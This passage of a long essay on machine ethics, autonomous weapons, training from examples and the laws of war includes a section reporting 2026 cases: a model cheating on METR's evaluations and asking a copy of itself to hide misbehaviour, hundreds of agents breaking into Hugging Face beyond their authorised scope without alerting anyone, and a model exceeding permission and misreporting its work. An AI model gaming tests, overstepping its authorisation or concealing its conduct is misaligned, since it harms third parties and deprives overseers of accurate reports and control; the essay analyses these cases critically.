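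Like Wittgenstein's teacher, Howard has to hope that his pupil will go on from the examples as he would. Experiments would have to show whether it does, because the uncodifiability claim alone cannot settle the question. Philosophical Disquisitions adds another possibility, copying a human brain in a computer, which would need neither rules nor lessons. Purves and colleagues think it very unlikely that a machine could come to match human moral judgement, but they concede that it is possible. Their first argument would not apply to such a machine, so they rely on a second.

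### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection is that a weapon cannot act for the right reasons. Simpson (2024) points out in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that this objection applies even to machines whose moral decisions are as good as people's. In everyday life, reasons can change what an act is. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the man wants to cheer her up, but spiteful if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous. Purves and colleagues think that reasons matter even more when someone decides who will die. They also think that to act for a reason, an agent must have something like a belief about what counts as a reason, or must hold some consideration in mind as important, and that a computer can do neither.

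They illustrate this with a sociopathic soldier, in a passage that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier fights in a just war, obeys orders, never attacks civilians and never uses excessive force. But he does not see the suffering of the people he kills as a reason not to kill them. They argue that anyone who would object to sending him into battle should object to sending a machine for the same reason. Some of the unease about sending him may come from doubt that he would keep to the rules when they became inconvenient, so readers who set this doubt aside may find less to object to.

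Purves and colleagues admit that machines may make fewer mistakes about facts and carry out decisions more reliably. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that has no moral judgement but does so only 5% of the time. If each attacked 1,000 targets, the soldier would be wrong 200 times and the machine 50. It would be hard to justify the 150 additional shootings to the victims on the grounds that the soldier had better reasons.

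Purves and colleagues say that there is always a strong reason against letting a machine make lethal decisions, but that this reason could be outweighed if the machine were morally much better than human soldiers. Their objection applies to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, because it would choose its victims without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose its victims. Yet they accept that the discriminating mine would be a moral improvement in that it would spare civilians. This second objection would therefore still apply however reliable machines became, but it supports something weaker than an absolute ban.

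*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares machines with real soldiers. A soldier may shoot out of hatred or revenge, which a machine cannot do. The paper argues that a weapon incapable of acting for wrong reasons is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. This reply is persuasive if bad motives are what matters. Purves and colleagues could answer that lacking hatred is not the same as recognising that a life has value.

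Dombrovszki doubts that soldiers need the right reasons. He argues that in an army it may be enough for the commanders who give the orders to have them, and that armies want machines without moral feelings because such machines will follow orders exactly. He also asks why the objection would not rule out driverless cars, which must sometimes choose whom to hit. Purves and colleagues reply that cars exist for peaceful purposes and rarely face such choices, whereas weapons routinely make lethal decisions. If that distinction fails, they are willing to hold cars to the same standard.

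The appeal to commanders works best when the commander knows whom the weapon will attack. If she only switches it on and it finds its own targets, her good reasons for the mission may have little to do with why it kills a particular person. But she often knows just as little about the people under an artillery barrage, so the objection may count equally against artillery. In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for a difference between the two cases in what soldiers owe one another. They suggest that soldiers accept the risk of being killed by other people, who can understand the value of a human life, and that this acceptance does not extend to machines.

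### Trolleys and the halting problem

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler try to prove mathematically that a machine cannot always act morally. They start from the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for a group of children and a bystander can divert it towards some workmen. Neither choice is fully right. In their second case, a villainess at the switch seems about to send the trolley towards the workmen, and the bystander can stop her only by shooting her. The bystander does not know that she is at that moment deciding to give up crime. In the third case she does pull the lever, but the switch has rusted solid, so shooting her would again do needless harm. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that people would do no better than robots in any of these cases.

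In their fourth case, the villainess has written the software for a new automatic switch. A robot guard has the complete program, so no information is missing, and it must decide whether any input could make the switch send a train onto a track where people are working. If one could, the guard must keep her in custody; otherwise it must release her and let her install the switch. The program always determines the right answer, but no algorithm can find that answer for every possible program.

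The proof depends on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program *A* always answered this correctly. A programmer could use it to build another program, *A*′, which takes the text of any program and uses *A* to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If *A* answers yes, *A*′ goes into an endless loop, and if *A* answers no, *A*′ stops. So when *A*′ receives its own text, it runs for ever if *A* answers that it will stop, and stops if *A* answers that it will not. *A* is wrong in both cases, so no program can always answer the halting problem correctly.

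The villainess can hide this problem in her software. She includes a calculation and lets it run for a number of steps that depends on the length of the input. If the calculation finishes within that limit, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it behaves normally. Each run is short, but some input will cause a disaster if and only if the calculation would eventually finish. A guard that could always tell safe software from unsafe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

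There is little reason to think a human guard could do better, though Englert and colleagues make no claim about this. The hidden calculation might check even numbers in turn, starting from 4, and finish when it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach asked whether such a number exists in 1742, and mathematicians worked on the question for more than two and a half centuries without finding out. A human guard with the program in front of him would be as stuck as the robot. If a computer could in principle carry out human thought, the theorem applies to people directly. If not, someone would still have to show that people can solve problems of this kind that no program can.

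The example also has little to do with whether morality can be written as rules. The guard has a clear moral rule and lacks only a mathematical fact. Englert and colleagues admit that the impossibility concerns the worst case and that such cases may be rare. The guard could also refuse to install software it cannot verify and let the engineer go home, but the example rules this out by allowing only two choices. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar way out themselves, which is to make manufacturers supply a proof of correctness that a computer can check. Checking such a proof is routine, even though finding one may be impossible.

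They nevertheless think their result strengthens the case for banning autonomous weapons. They also worry that a government might misuse it by describing a massacre as a provably unavoidable error. The theorem would not support that excuse, because it shows only that a machine must fail in some cases, and the government would have to show that the massacre was one of them.

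## Learning from examples instead of writing rules

Thompson, Dreyfus and McDowell each describe knowledge that people cannot fully write down. Engineers no longer have to write most of it down, because they can train a machine on text and pictures that people made for other purposes. The machine learns a good deal of everyday knowledge that its makers never stated, so training is the strongest reply to the argument from common sense.

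### What a model learns by predicting words

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It is trained much like an image classifier, with the same measure of error and the same small changes to the parameters. But nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is whatever the writer wrote next.

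Suppose the training text includes the sentence "She left the ice cream on the dashboard, and when she came back it had melted." Memorising it would help the model predict "melted" only in that sentence. To reduce errors on thousands of other sentences about butter, candles and snow, training has to make the model's predictions depend somehow on what warmth does to things. The writer didn't mention that parked cars get hot, because readers know it, but that fact still affected the wording. Cyc's staff asked what readers of a text must already know and wrote the answers by hand. Training recovers much of the same knowledge from its effects on what people write.

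Developers then train the model to follow instructions. People write good answers to some requests, and for other requests they choose the better of two answers. A second network learns to predict those choices. Developers use it to score the model's answers, and they adjust the model until its answers score well.

After that, a short instruction can replace a long one. The owner of the kitchen robot could say "clear the table, but leave anything that someone is coming back to". A robot with a good language model could connect the napkin on the chair and the cut-up meat with a diner who means to return, because many descriptions of meals link them. She still couldn't write down everything she knows about dinner, so the second step of the argument holds. The third step no longer follows so easily, because the specification now includes billions of sentences by other people, which may convey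 what she can't. Only tests can show whether they do, and researchers have found it hard to design a good one.

### The Winograd schemas

In his 1972 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd described city councillors who refuse some demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the councillors, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers seem to rely on what they know about councils and protests.

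In the best-known Winograd schema, a pair of sentences describes a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large in one version and too small in the other. Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 to use pairs like this as a test of machine understanding. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts what happened to the test. Levesque excluded pairs that a program could solve by matching words. He ruled out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out a sentence about a racing car that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

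A program taking the test received one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picked the nearest noun would be right for one sentence in the pair and wrong for the other, so it would score 50% on average. The test's designers expected people to score close to 100%. People could draw on many kinds of knowledge to answer, including how sacks stack and whether someone should be grateful to a friend who paid for their education. In 2011 it seemed reasonable to think that a program would need the same knowledge as people.

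At the only competition, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others contained knowledge hand-written for published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original 285 sentences to 2018, when a system reached 57.1%. Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and Keisuke Sakaguchi's team reached 90.1% that November. Both systems were adapted from language models that had already learned from large amounts of text.

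Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a February 2011 email to Davis. He expected engineers to find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped create the test, concluded that he was right. People find the test easy and anyone can mark it, but it does not adequately measure common sense. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. When other researchers removed accidental clues and tightened the scoring, scores dropped significantly. Sakaguchi's team had also written about 44,000 new problems and filtered out many that could be solved by word association. On the remaining problems, the best models of 2019 scored at most 79.1%, compared with 94% for people.

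People use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, but it was a mistake to assume that a machine must do so too. One high score is therefore weak evidence that a machine has common sense. But this doesn't show that later models lack it, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the harder problems in 2023. Anyone who had cited pronouns in 2011 as something machines could not manage would have had to withdraw the example in 2019.

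### Everyday questions and household robots

Newer tests are designed to avoid familiar patterns. In one published question from *SimpleBench* (2024), a cook puts ice cubes into a pan while frying a crispy egg. The question gives the average number of cubes added per minute and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. It looks like an arithmetic problem, but the answer is none, because the ice has melted. Nine people averaged 83.7% on the full set of questions, while the best model at first scored 41.7%. By mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 62.4%. A model can therefore have learned from many sentences that ice melts and still calculate as though it didn't, though this happens less often with each generation.

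Robots can now draw on the same training. A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on pictures and text from the internet. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work, so that it can move an arm in response to a camera image and an instruction. Brohan, Brown and colleagues showed in *RT-2* (2023) that some knowledge carries over. When asked for something that could serve as a hammer, their robot picked up a rock, though no recording had shown it doing so. In unfamiliar settings it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It learned from the internet data when to use the movements in the recordings in new situations, but it didn't learn new movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot with its π0.5 model could put dishes in the sink and tidy bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

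Such controllers do not always act on this knowledge. *When Vision Overrides Language* found that they tend to carry out the usual task for a scene even when the instruction asks for another. They may also ignore dangers that nobody mentions. *IS-Bench* (2025) gave household agents 161 simulated tasks with 388 safety risks, many of which arose only during the task. Agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 often failed to deal with these risks. Prompting the agents to reason about safety helped, but reduced the number of tasks they completed. Those models have since been replaced, so the result supports only the "not yet" claim.

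*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested judgement about larger decisions. The researchers had a language model recall moments from 824 works, mostly science fiction, in which a robot or computer made a choice, and list good and bad alternatives. In one moment, the rubbish-compacting robot from the film *WALL-E* finds a green sprout growing in a boot. It can look after the sprout, for example, or crush it and keep the boot. This produced 9,056 questions. People marked 264 answers to 51 of them as acceptable or not, and the researchers used the answers they agreed on.

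The model's choices matched people's judgements 79.4% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the fictional machines' choices. That comparison makes the model look better than it should, since many of the plots depend on a machine behaving badly. With a "constitution" in its prompt, a list of rules generated from the same kind of material, the model's score rose to 95.8%.

Under an adversarial prompt, the same model scored 23.3% without a constitution and 92.3% with one. The prompt changed the model's choices but not its parameters, so whatever the model had learned about right and wrong was still there.

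The test has limits. The model answered questions in writing and did not control a robot. Its training text probably included much discussion of these famous stories. Some questions also get the plot wrong, including one about *The Terminator* that gives the wrong reason for the nuclear strike. The researchers kept only cases of agreement, so they left out the hard ones. Sermanet and colleagues also report that their constitutions were among the best on ASIMOV, a benchmark based on real photographs and hospital injury reports, but they warn against using the rules where safety must be guaranteed. One generated rule, which could plausibly have come from stories about robot uprisings, let a robot start violence against people in immediate self-defence.

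### When the score and the goal come apart

Text supplies background knowledge, but developers also have to tell the machine what to aim for, usually with a score. Suppose the kitchen robot learns by trial and error and earns one point for each plate it puts in the dishwasher. The robot has ten minutes, and there are ten plates on the table. Clearing a plate takes one minute, and checking whether the diner has finished takes another. Nine diners have finished and one is on the phone. The family values each finished plate cleared at 1 and a ruined dinner at −10.

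| Method | Score | Worth to the family |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 10 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Always check | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |

Training raises the score, so it produces a robot that never checks whether a meal is finished, even if the robot could easily have recognised the interrupted meal. The owner can subtract ten points for every ruined dinner, but then something has to detect that a dinner was ruined. If the robot loses points only when a guest complains, it loses none for throwing away the dinners of guests who are too polite to complain.

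Trained systems have exploited real scores in stranger ways. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it earned. It earned plenty of points by circling a group of targets, and never finished the race. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield discuss this case in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), a paper on what AI designers can learn from contracts.

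Economists have studied the same difficulty with employees. If a school pays teachers according to test results, they may spend their time on test practice and neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better, even when test results are easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers of driverless cars might have to weaken the reward for speed so that less reliable rewards for cooperative driving have an effect. Weakening a reward helps only if something else favours the neglected task. A salaried teacher may still teach problem-solving because she cares about her pupils. But if the owner halves the kitchen robot's points, never checking still scores higher, 5 to about 2, because nothing in the robot's training rewards checking.

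### Several rules that fit the same examples

Two machines may both score perfectly and still have learned different rules. Suppose that at a thousand recorded dinners, everyone who had finished put their knife and fork together and left the room, and nobody left for any other reason. One robot might learn to clear a plate when the cutlery is together, and another to clear it when the chair is empty. Both would get every recorded dinner right, including those the engineers had kept back for testing. But if a guest leaves to take a phone call, with her knife and fork apart, the first robot will leave her plate alone and the second will clear it.

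Researchers call this underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained groups of networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Networks that detected eye disease did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Engineers could not tell from the standard test which network to choose, just as Wittgenstein's teacher could not tell from his pupil's right answers up to 1,000 how the pupil would continue.

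A machine can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The system was rewarded for getting the coin, which was what the researchers wanted. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the character still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The system had learned to go right, which had worked just as well during training. This was different from exploiting a loophole, because the system earned nothing by missing the coin.

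Placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common. Broad training on text and pictures helps in a similar way, because it includes examples that separate many things that would always occur together in a smaller collection. But engineers can deliberately vary the coin's position only if they realize that position might matter, just as the designers at Thule needed to think of the moon.

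### Contracts and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that careless engineering doesn't fully explain these failures, because people can't write complete instructions for each other either. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop, and whether the buyer must pay for rotten peas. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance. People don't write such contracts because they can't foresee everything, more clauses cost money, and a court may be unable to verify the facts a clause depends on. Sometimes people leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

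Designers of reward functions face similar limits, so the paper calls faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models. A complete contract with a model would need to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer, and there are far too many pairs. This argument is about practical feasibility and doesn't depend on Thompson's stronger claim of impossibility.

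People hire one another on incomplete contracts every day, and these contracts usually work. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, it will knock the vase over. A worker paid per box will walk around it, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed of breaking it. Lawyers say her contract has implied terms, which courts and customs supply.

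No fixed rule about vases could replace those terms. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, she should hurry and let the vase break. If the patients believe the vase is sacred and that breaking it would anger the gods, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to be able to predict what the people around it would condemn. They consider programming a community's values into the robot as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

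In 2018 that was a distant hope. A current language model, told about the boxes and the vase, will normally suggest going around the vase, and can explain why the injured patients change the answer. But the employee who predicts that people would object also has a reason to act on that prediction, because she could be blamed or dismissed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognised that such penalties would be hard to transfer to a machine, and proposed that its training should penalise actions it expects people to condemn. A machine may therefore break the vase because it doesn't predict that anyone would mind, or because it does predict this but gives it too little weight. More knowledge would help only in the first case.

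### Knowing the limits and crossing them

The distinction matters for three cases from 2026. The first began as an ordinary measurement by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

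METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. On another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

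If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the time horizon is more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because no attempts remain for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although both describe the same attempts, because the highest measures how well the model obtains a passing mark and the lowest measures how well it does what the testers asked.

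Some of this cheating could be misunderstanding, since METR thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often it happens. But OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A lack of common sense is not the most likely cause of those incidents, because an instruction to hide something is hard to explain unless something in the system registered that people would object. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

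The second case has more detailed evidence, because investigators could read what the systems wrote while deciding what to do. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Each task identifies a weakness in a program, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. Some tasks were impossible by mistake.

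METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

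Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the weaknesses. But they assumed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

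The agents' written reasoning shows that they did not think the attack on Hugging Face was part of the assignment, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that it was. One agent noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents did act on their doubts, and could make quite fine ethical distinctions even during the break-in. One refused to take part. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get in.

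So most of the agents apparently had the relevant common sense but did not act on it. They may have lacked it on one point, though. An employee who finds an assignment impossible would usually tell the person who set it. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that there was no user to tell, and they did not look for another way to report. They may have been indifferent, or they may have failed to see that the situation was no longer a test.

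These findings need some caution because METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable, and based some conclusions on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. What an agent writes before it acts may also not be what caused the action. But even if many of the details were wrong, agents would still often write that something is out of scope and then do it anyway.

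People also go along with things they know are wrong, as the surveys of soldiers and Marines who would not report a comrade suggest. But 700 soldiers were all brought up differently, and some of them usually object. The agents were copies of a few models, so hundreds of them were likely to share any weakness found in one.

The third case is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued with a project without asking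 the user's permission, and used external tools when that was unsafe.

The model had also become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This may be the same problem the teachers had. A developer can easily measure whether an agent finished the task, but whether it should have stopped to ask depends on what the user would have wanted. However, OpenAI has not said that its training rewards caused the problem, and was still investigating.

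The published evidence does not show whether the model lacked common sense in this case. An agent that uses an unsafe tool may not have recognised where its permission ended, or may have recognised it and continued anyway. The model's inaccurate reports suggest that it recognised the limit, but a model can also misdescribe its own work by mistake. OpenAI could test this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether the user had authorised each step. If it usually answered correctly, teaching it more about permission would not solve the problem.

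### A specification that asks for judgement

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, assumes that rules have limits and favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. It tries to give Claude such a thorough understanding of the relevant considerations that Claude could work out any sensible rules itself and find the best action in situations those rules fail to anticipate. This aim resembles McDowell's description of a virtuous person.

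When Anthropic announced Claude's constitution, it wrote that it needed to explain to models why it wants certain behaviour, "rather than merely specify what we want them to do". These explanations are still part of the specification in the broad sense. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the document directly in training, both to generate practice material and to rank the model's responses. The legal scholar Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, points out that it defines terms, ranks priorities and works through examples, although many parts offer broad principles instead of clear rules.

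Such a document would have been useless to the designers of an expert system, who would have had to define "genuine care" before the program could use the term. It can guide a language model because the model has already learned from other people's writing how they use such words. This is real progress on the problem with Smith's refrigerator contract, which also depended on a reader with common sense.

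But a reader can understand a document and still not follow it. The agents who attacked Hugging Face understood the limits of their assignment but didn't follow them. Anthropic compares its approach to trusting senior professionals to use their judgement rather than follow a rigid checklist. People trust a senior surgeon partly because colleagues have watched her work for years, and because she could lose her licence. A new model has no such record or licence, so its developers have to rely on tests, which are less informative if the model's behaviour depends on how the tests are scored.

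Anthropic concedes that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, so it keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour, including a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons. Such a ban needs relatively little foresight, because the model can refuse any request that comes close, and an unnecessary refusal usually does limited harm. A rule that forbids a lander to shut off its engines high above the ground works the same way. A machine can't use either rule to decide when a dangerous action is justified. Under the constitution, that decision would have to depend on the model's judgement.

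## The laws of war as instructions for a machine

Governments have already agreed on many of the rules a weapon would need to follow. *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on whom armies may attack and how. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it. Its central principles are also part of customary law, as Asaro (2012) notes in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, so states that stayed out of the treaty must follow them too. But diplomats wrote these rules for people and left much to the reader's judgment.

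### Distinction

Under the Protocol, the parties to a conflict must "at all times distinguish between the civilian population and combatants" and attack only military objectives. Combatants are members of a party's organised armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains. A civilian is anyone who belongs neither to those forces nor to a few related groups, such as militias. An attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Combatants gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

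To follow these rules, a machine would have to detect people, uniforms, weapons, wounds and raised hands. It would then have to judge whether a man belongs to an armed group, whether his actions count as taking part in the fighting, and whether he means to surrender. The Protocol forbids fighters to pose as civilians but permits camouflage and decoys, so an enemy could legally make this harder with many tricks like the ones the marines used against DARPA's camera.

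In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) argues that nobody can rely on a machine to apply the principle of distinction. A computer can carry out any procedure written in a programming language, but the programmer has to specify every element in enough detail for the computer to follow it. The law does not supply that detail. By Sharkey's account, the 1949 Geneva Convention requires common sense, and the 1977 Protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. He adds that robots lack adequate sensors, and that even with better ones they would lack the common-sense reasoning to interpret what they detected.

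Sharkey's example of what machines could already do is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal. It looks the signal up in a database and dives onto the radar if it isn't friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

The negative definition of a civilian is less of an obstacle than Sharkey suggests, because a program that could recognise combatants could label everyone else a civilian. Recognising combatants is harder, because they are people who belong to an organisation, and membership isn't visible in an image. Training solves this less easily than it did for chairs, which anyone can label by looking at a photograph. A photograph doesn't show whether a man in ordinary clothes with a rifle is a fighter, so reliable labels would require information from outside the picture, such as what he did next.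 Without that information, people would have to guess the labels, and the classifier would learn to reproduce their guesses.

Some of Sharkey's evidence is out of date. He wrote that sensors might show that something was human but not much else. Vision-language models can now describe a person's clothes, posture and belongings, although they make the mistakes that Alzahrani and colleagues found. Sharkey's claim was also weaker than Thompson's. He suspected that human-level discrimination "may be computationally intractable", and conceded in a footnote that an unforeseen event could change his mind.

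In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman makes a similar argument based on how soldiers use rules. Nobody can know the exact conditions of a battle in advance, so the people who write orders and laws leave them somewhat vague and rely on soldiers to interpret them on the spot. Suchman considers this vagueness useful because it lets one rule cover situations its writers never imagined, but it works only if the soldier has what armies call situational awareness. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (Sharkey and Suchman, 2013) quotes an army definition that includes political, cultural, economic and demographic factors as well as military ones. For Suchman, situational awareness is a condition of lawful autonomy, because a machine without it cannot apply the principle of distinction, even if its software works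 perfectly.

She says that her argument rests on evidence about how people interpret rules, and that the burden of proof lies with those who think machines can interpret them too. In 2016 she could reply to machine-learning enthusiasts that their programs still needed data in prescribed formats. Language models have weakened that reply, because a weapon equipped with one could process a written briefing on local politics, the harvest and last night's fighting. But someone would still have to think to include the relevant fact in the briefing, or the weapon would have to infer it from its sensor data.

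Schieman (2022), who teaches at the US military academy at West Point, has some sympathy in *LAWS and the Law* with the view that a machine need not understand the law if it behaves lawfully. If machines trained on examples of lawful attacks complied with the law more often than soldiers do, both sides in a war could be better off. But he worries that such a machine would not learn that it must never deliberately target civilians. At best it would learn a rule very close to that one, and nobody could find out from its parameters where the two differed. The same problem arose with the two table-clearing robots that agreed on every recorded dinner, but here the difference would appear when the weapon fired.

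### Proportionality

Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected civilian harm is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A machine applying this rule would have to count the civilians nearby and predict what its weapon would do to them and their homes. It would also have to judge how much military advantage the attack would bring and whether that justified the harm.

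Sharkey divides the task into an easy problem, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm, and a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software called bugsplat for the easy problem. In Sharkey's example, an attack near a school with 200 children might kill 50 of them instead of all 200 if the software recommended a different bomb.

Suppose an enemy radio operator is working in a house on a village street, and planners have three weapons.

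| Weapon | Chance of killing the operator | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | 95% | 12 |
| Missile | 85% | 3 |
| Small drone | 60% | 1 |

A program can produce this table and recommend the drone if the planners want the fewest civilian deaths. The table does not show whether even one death would be excessive. If the operator is directing artillery onto a crowded town, killing him might save hundreds of people. If his army is about to surrender, killing him might achieve nothing. A camera over the house would show the same roof in both cases. The Protocol sets no number of civilian deaths that a given military advantage would justify. Like the council in Hart's example, the governments that adopted it had not decided every case in advance.

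A commander could spare the machine from weighing civilian harm against military advantage by setting a limit, such as no expected civilian deaths. The machine would then only have to estimate the harm. This is sensible for a short mission, but the commander's judgement can go out of date. A bridge may be well worth destroying before an enemy column crosses it but have little military value an hour later.

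Sharkey thinks the decision must stay with accountable commanders because it is qualitative and subjective. That doesn't prove a machine would decide worse. If experienced commanders disagree about the radio operator, a machine's answer might fall well within the range of their answers. But their disagreement would make the machine hard to test, since engineers would have no agreed answers to score it against.

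### Precautions

The Protocol also regulates how attackers reach their decisions. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

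A machine would therefore have to detect changes, such as a family walking into the house, as long as it could still abort the attack. It would have to judge which further checks were feasible, when it had checked enough, and whether a warning would save civilians or just let the enemy escape.

Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives his own views in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* on how commanders must verify targets. They do not need absolute certainty or the most advanced equipment, but they must use the best means reasonably available. If in doubt, they must get more information before attacking, and bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. He criticises American attempts to kill Iraqi leaders in 2003, some of which relied on tracing satellite phones that the owners might have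 given to someone else.

Quéguiner adds that targets that appear suddenly leave little time for such checks, so staff have to assess them quickly using criteria set beforehand. In Iraq, the assessment of civilian harm reportedly worked rather well for planned targets but much less well for sudden ones. A weapon that searches for its own targets would mostly encounter sudden ones.

A machine could take some precautions better than a person can. It could watch a house for days without losing concentration and keep checking until the last moment. Other precautions depend on people, since an officer might need to ask an informant or a neighbour to find out who lives in the house.

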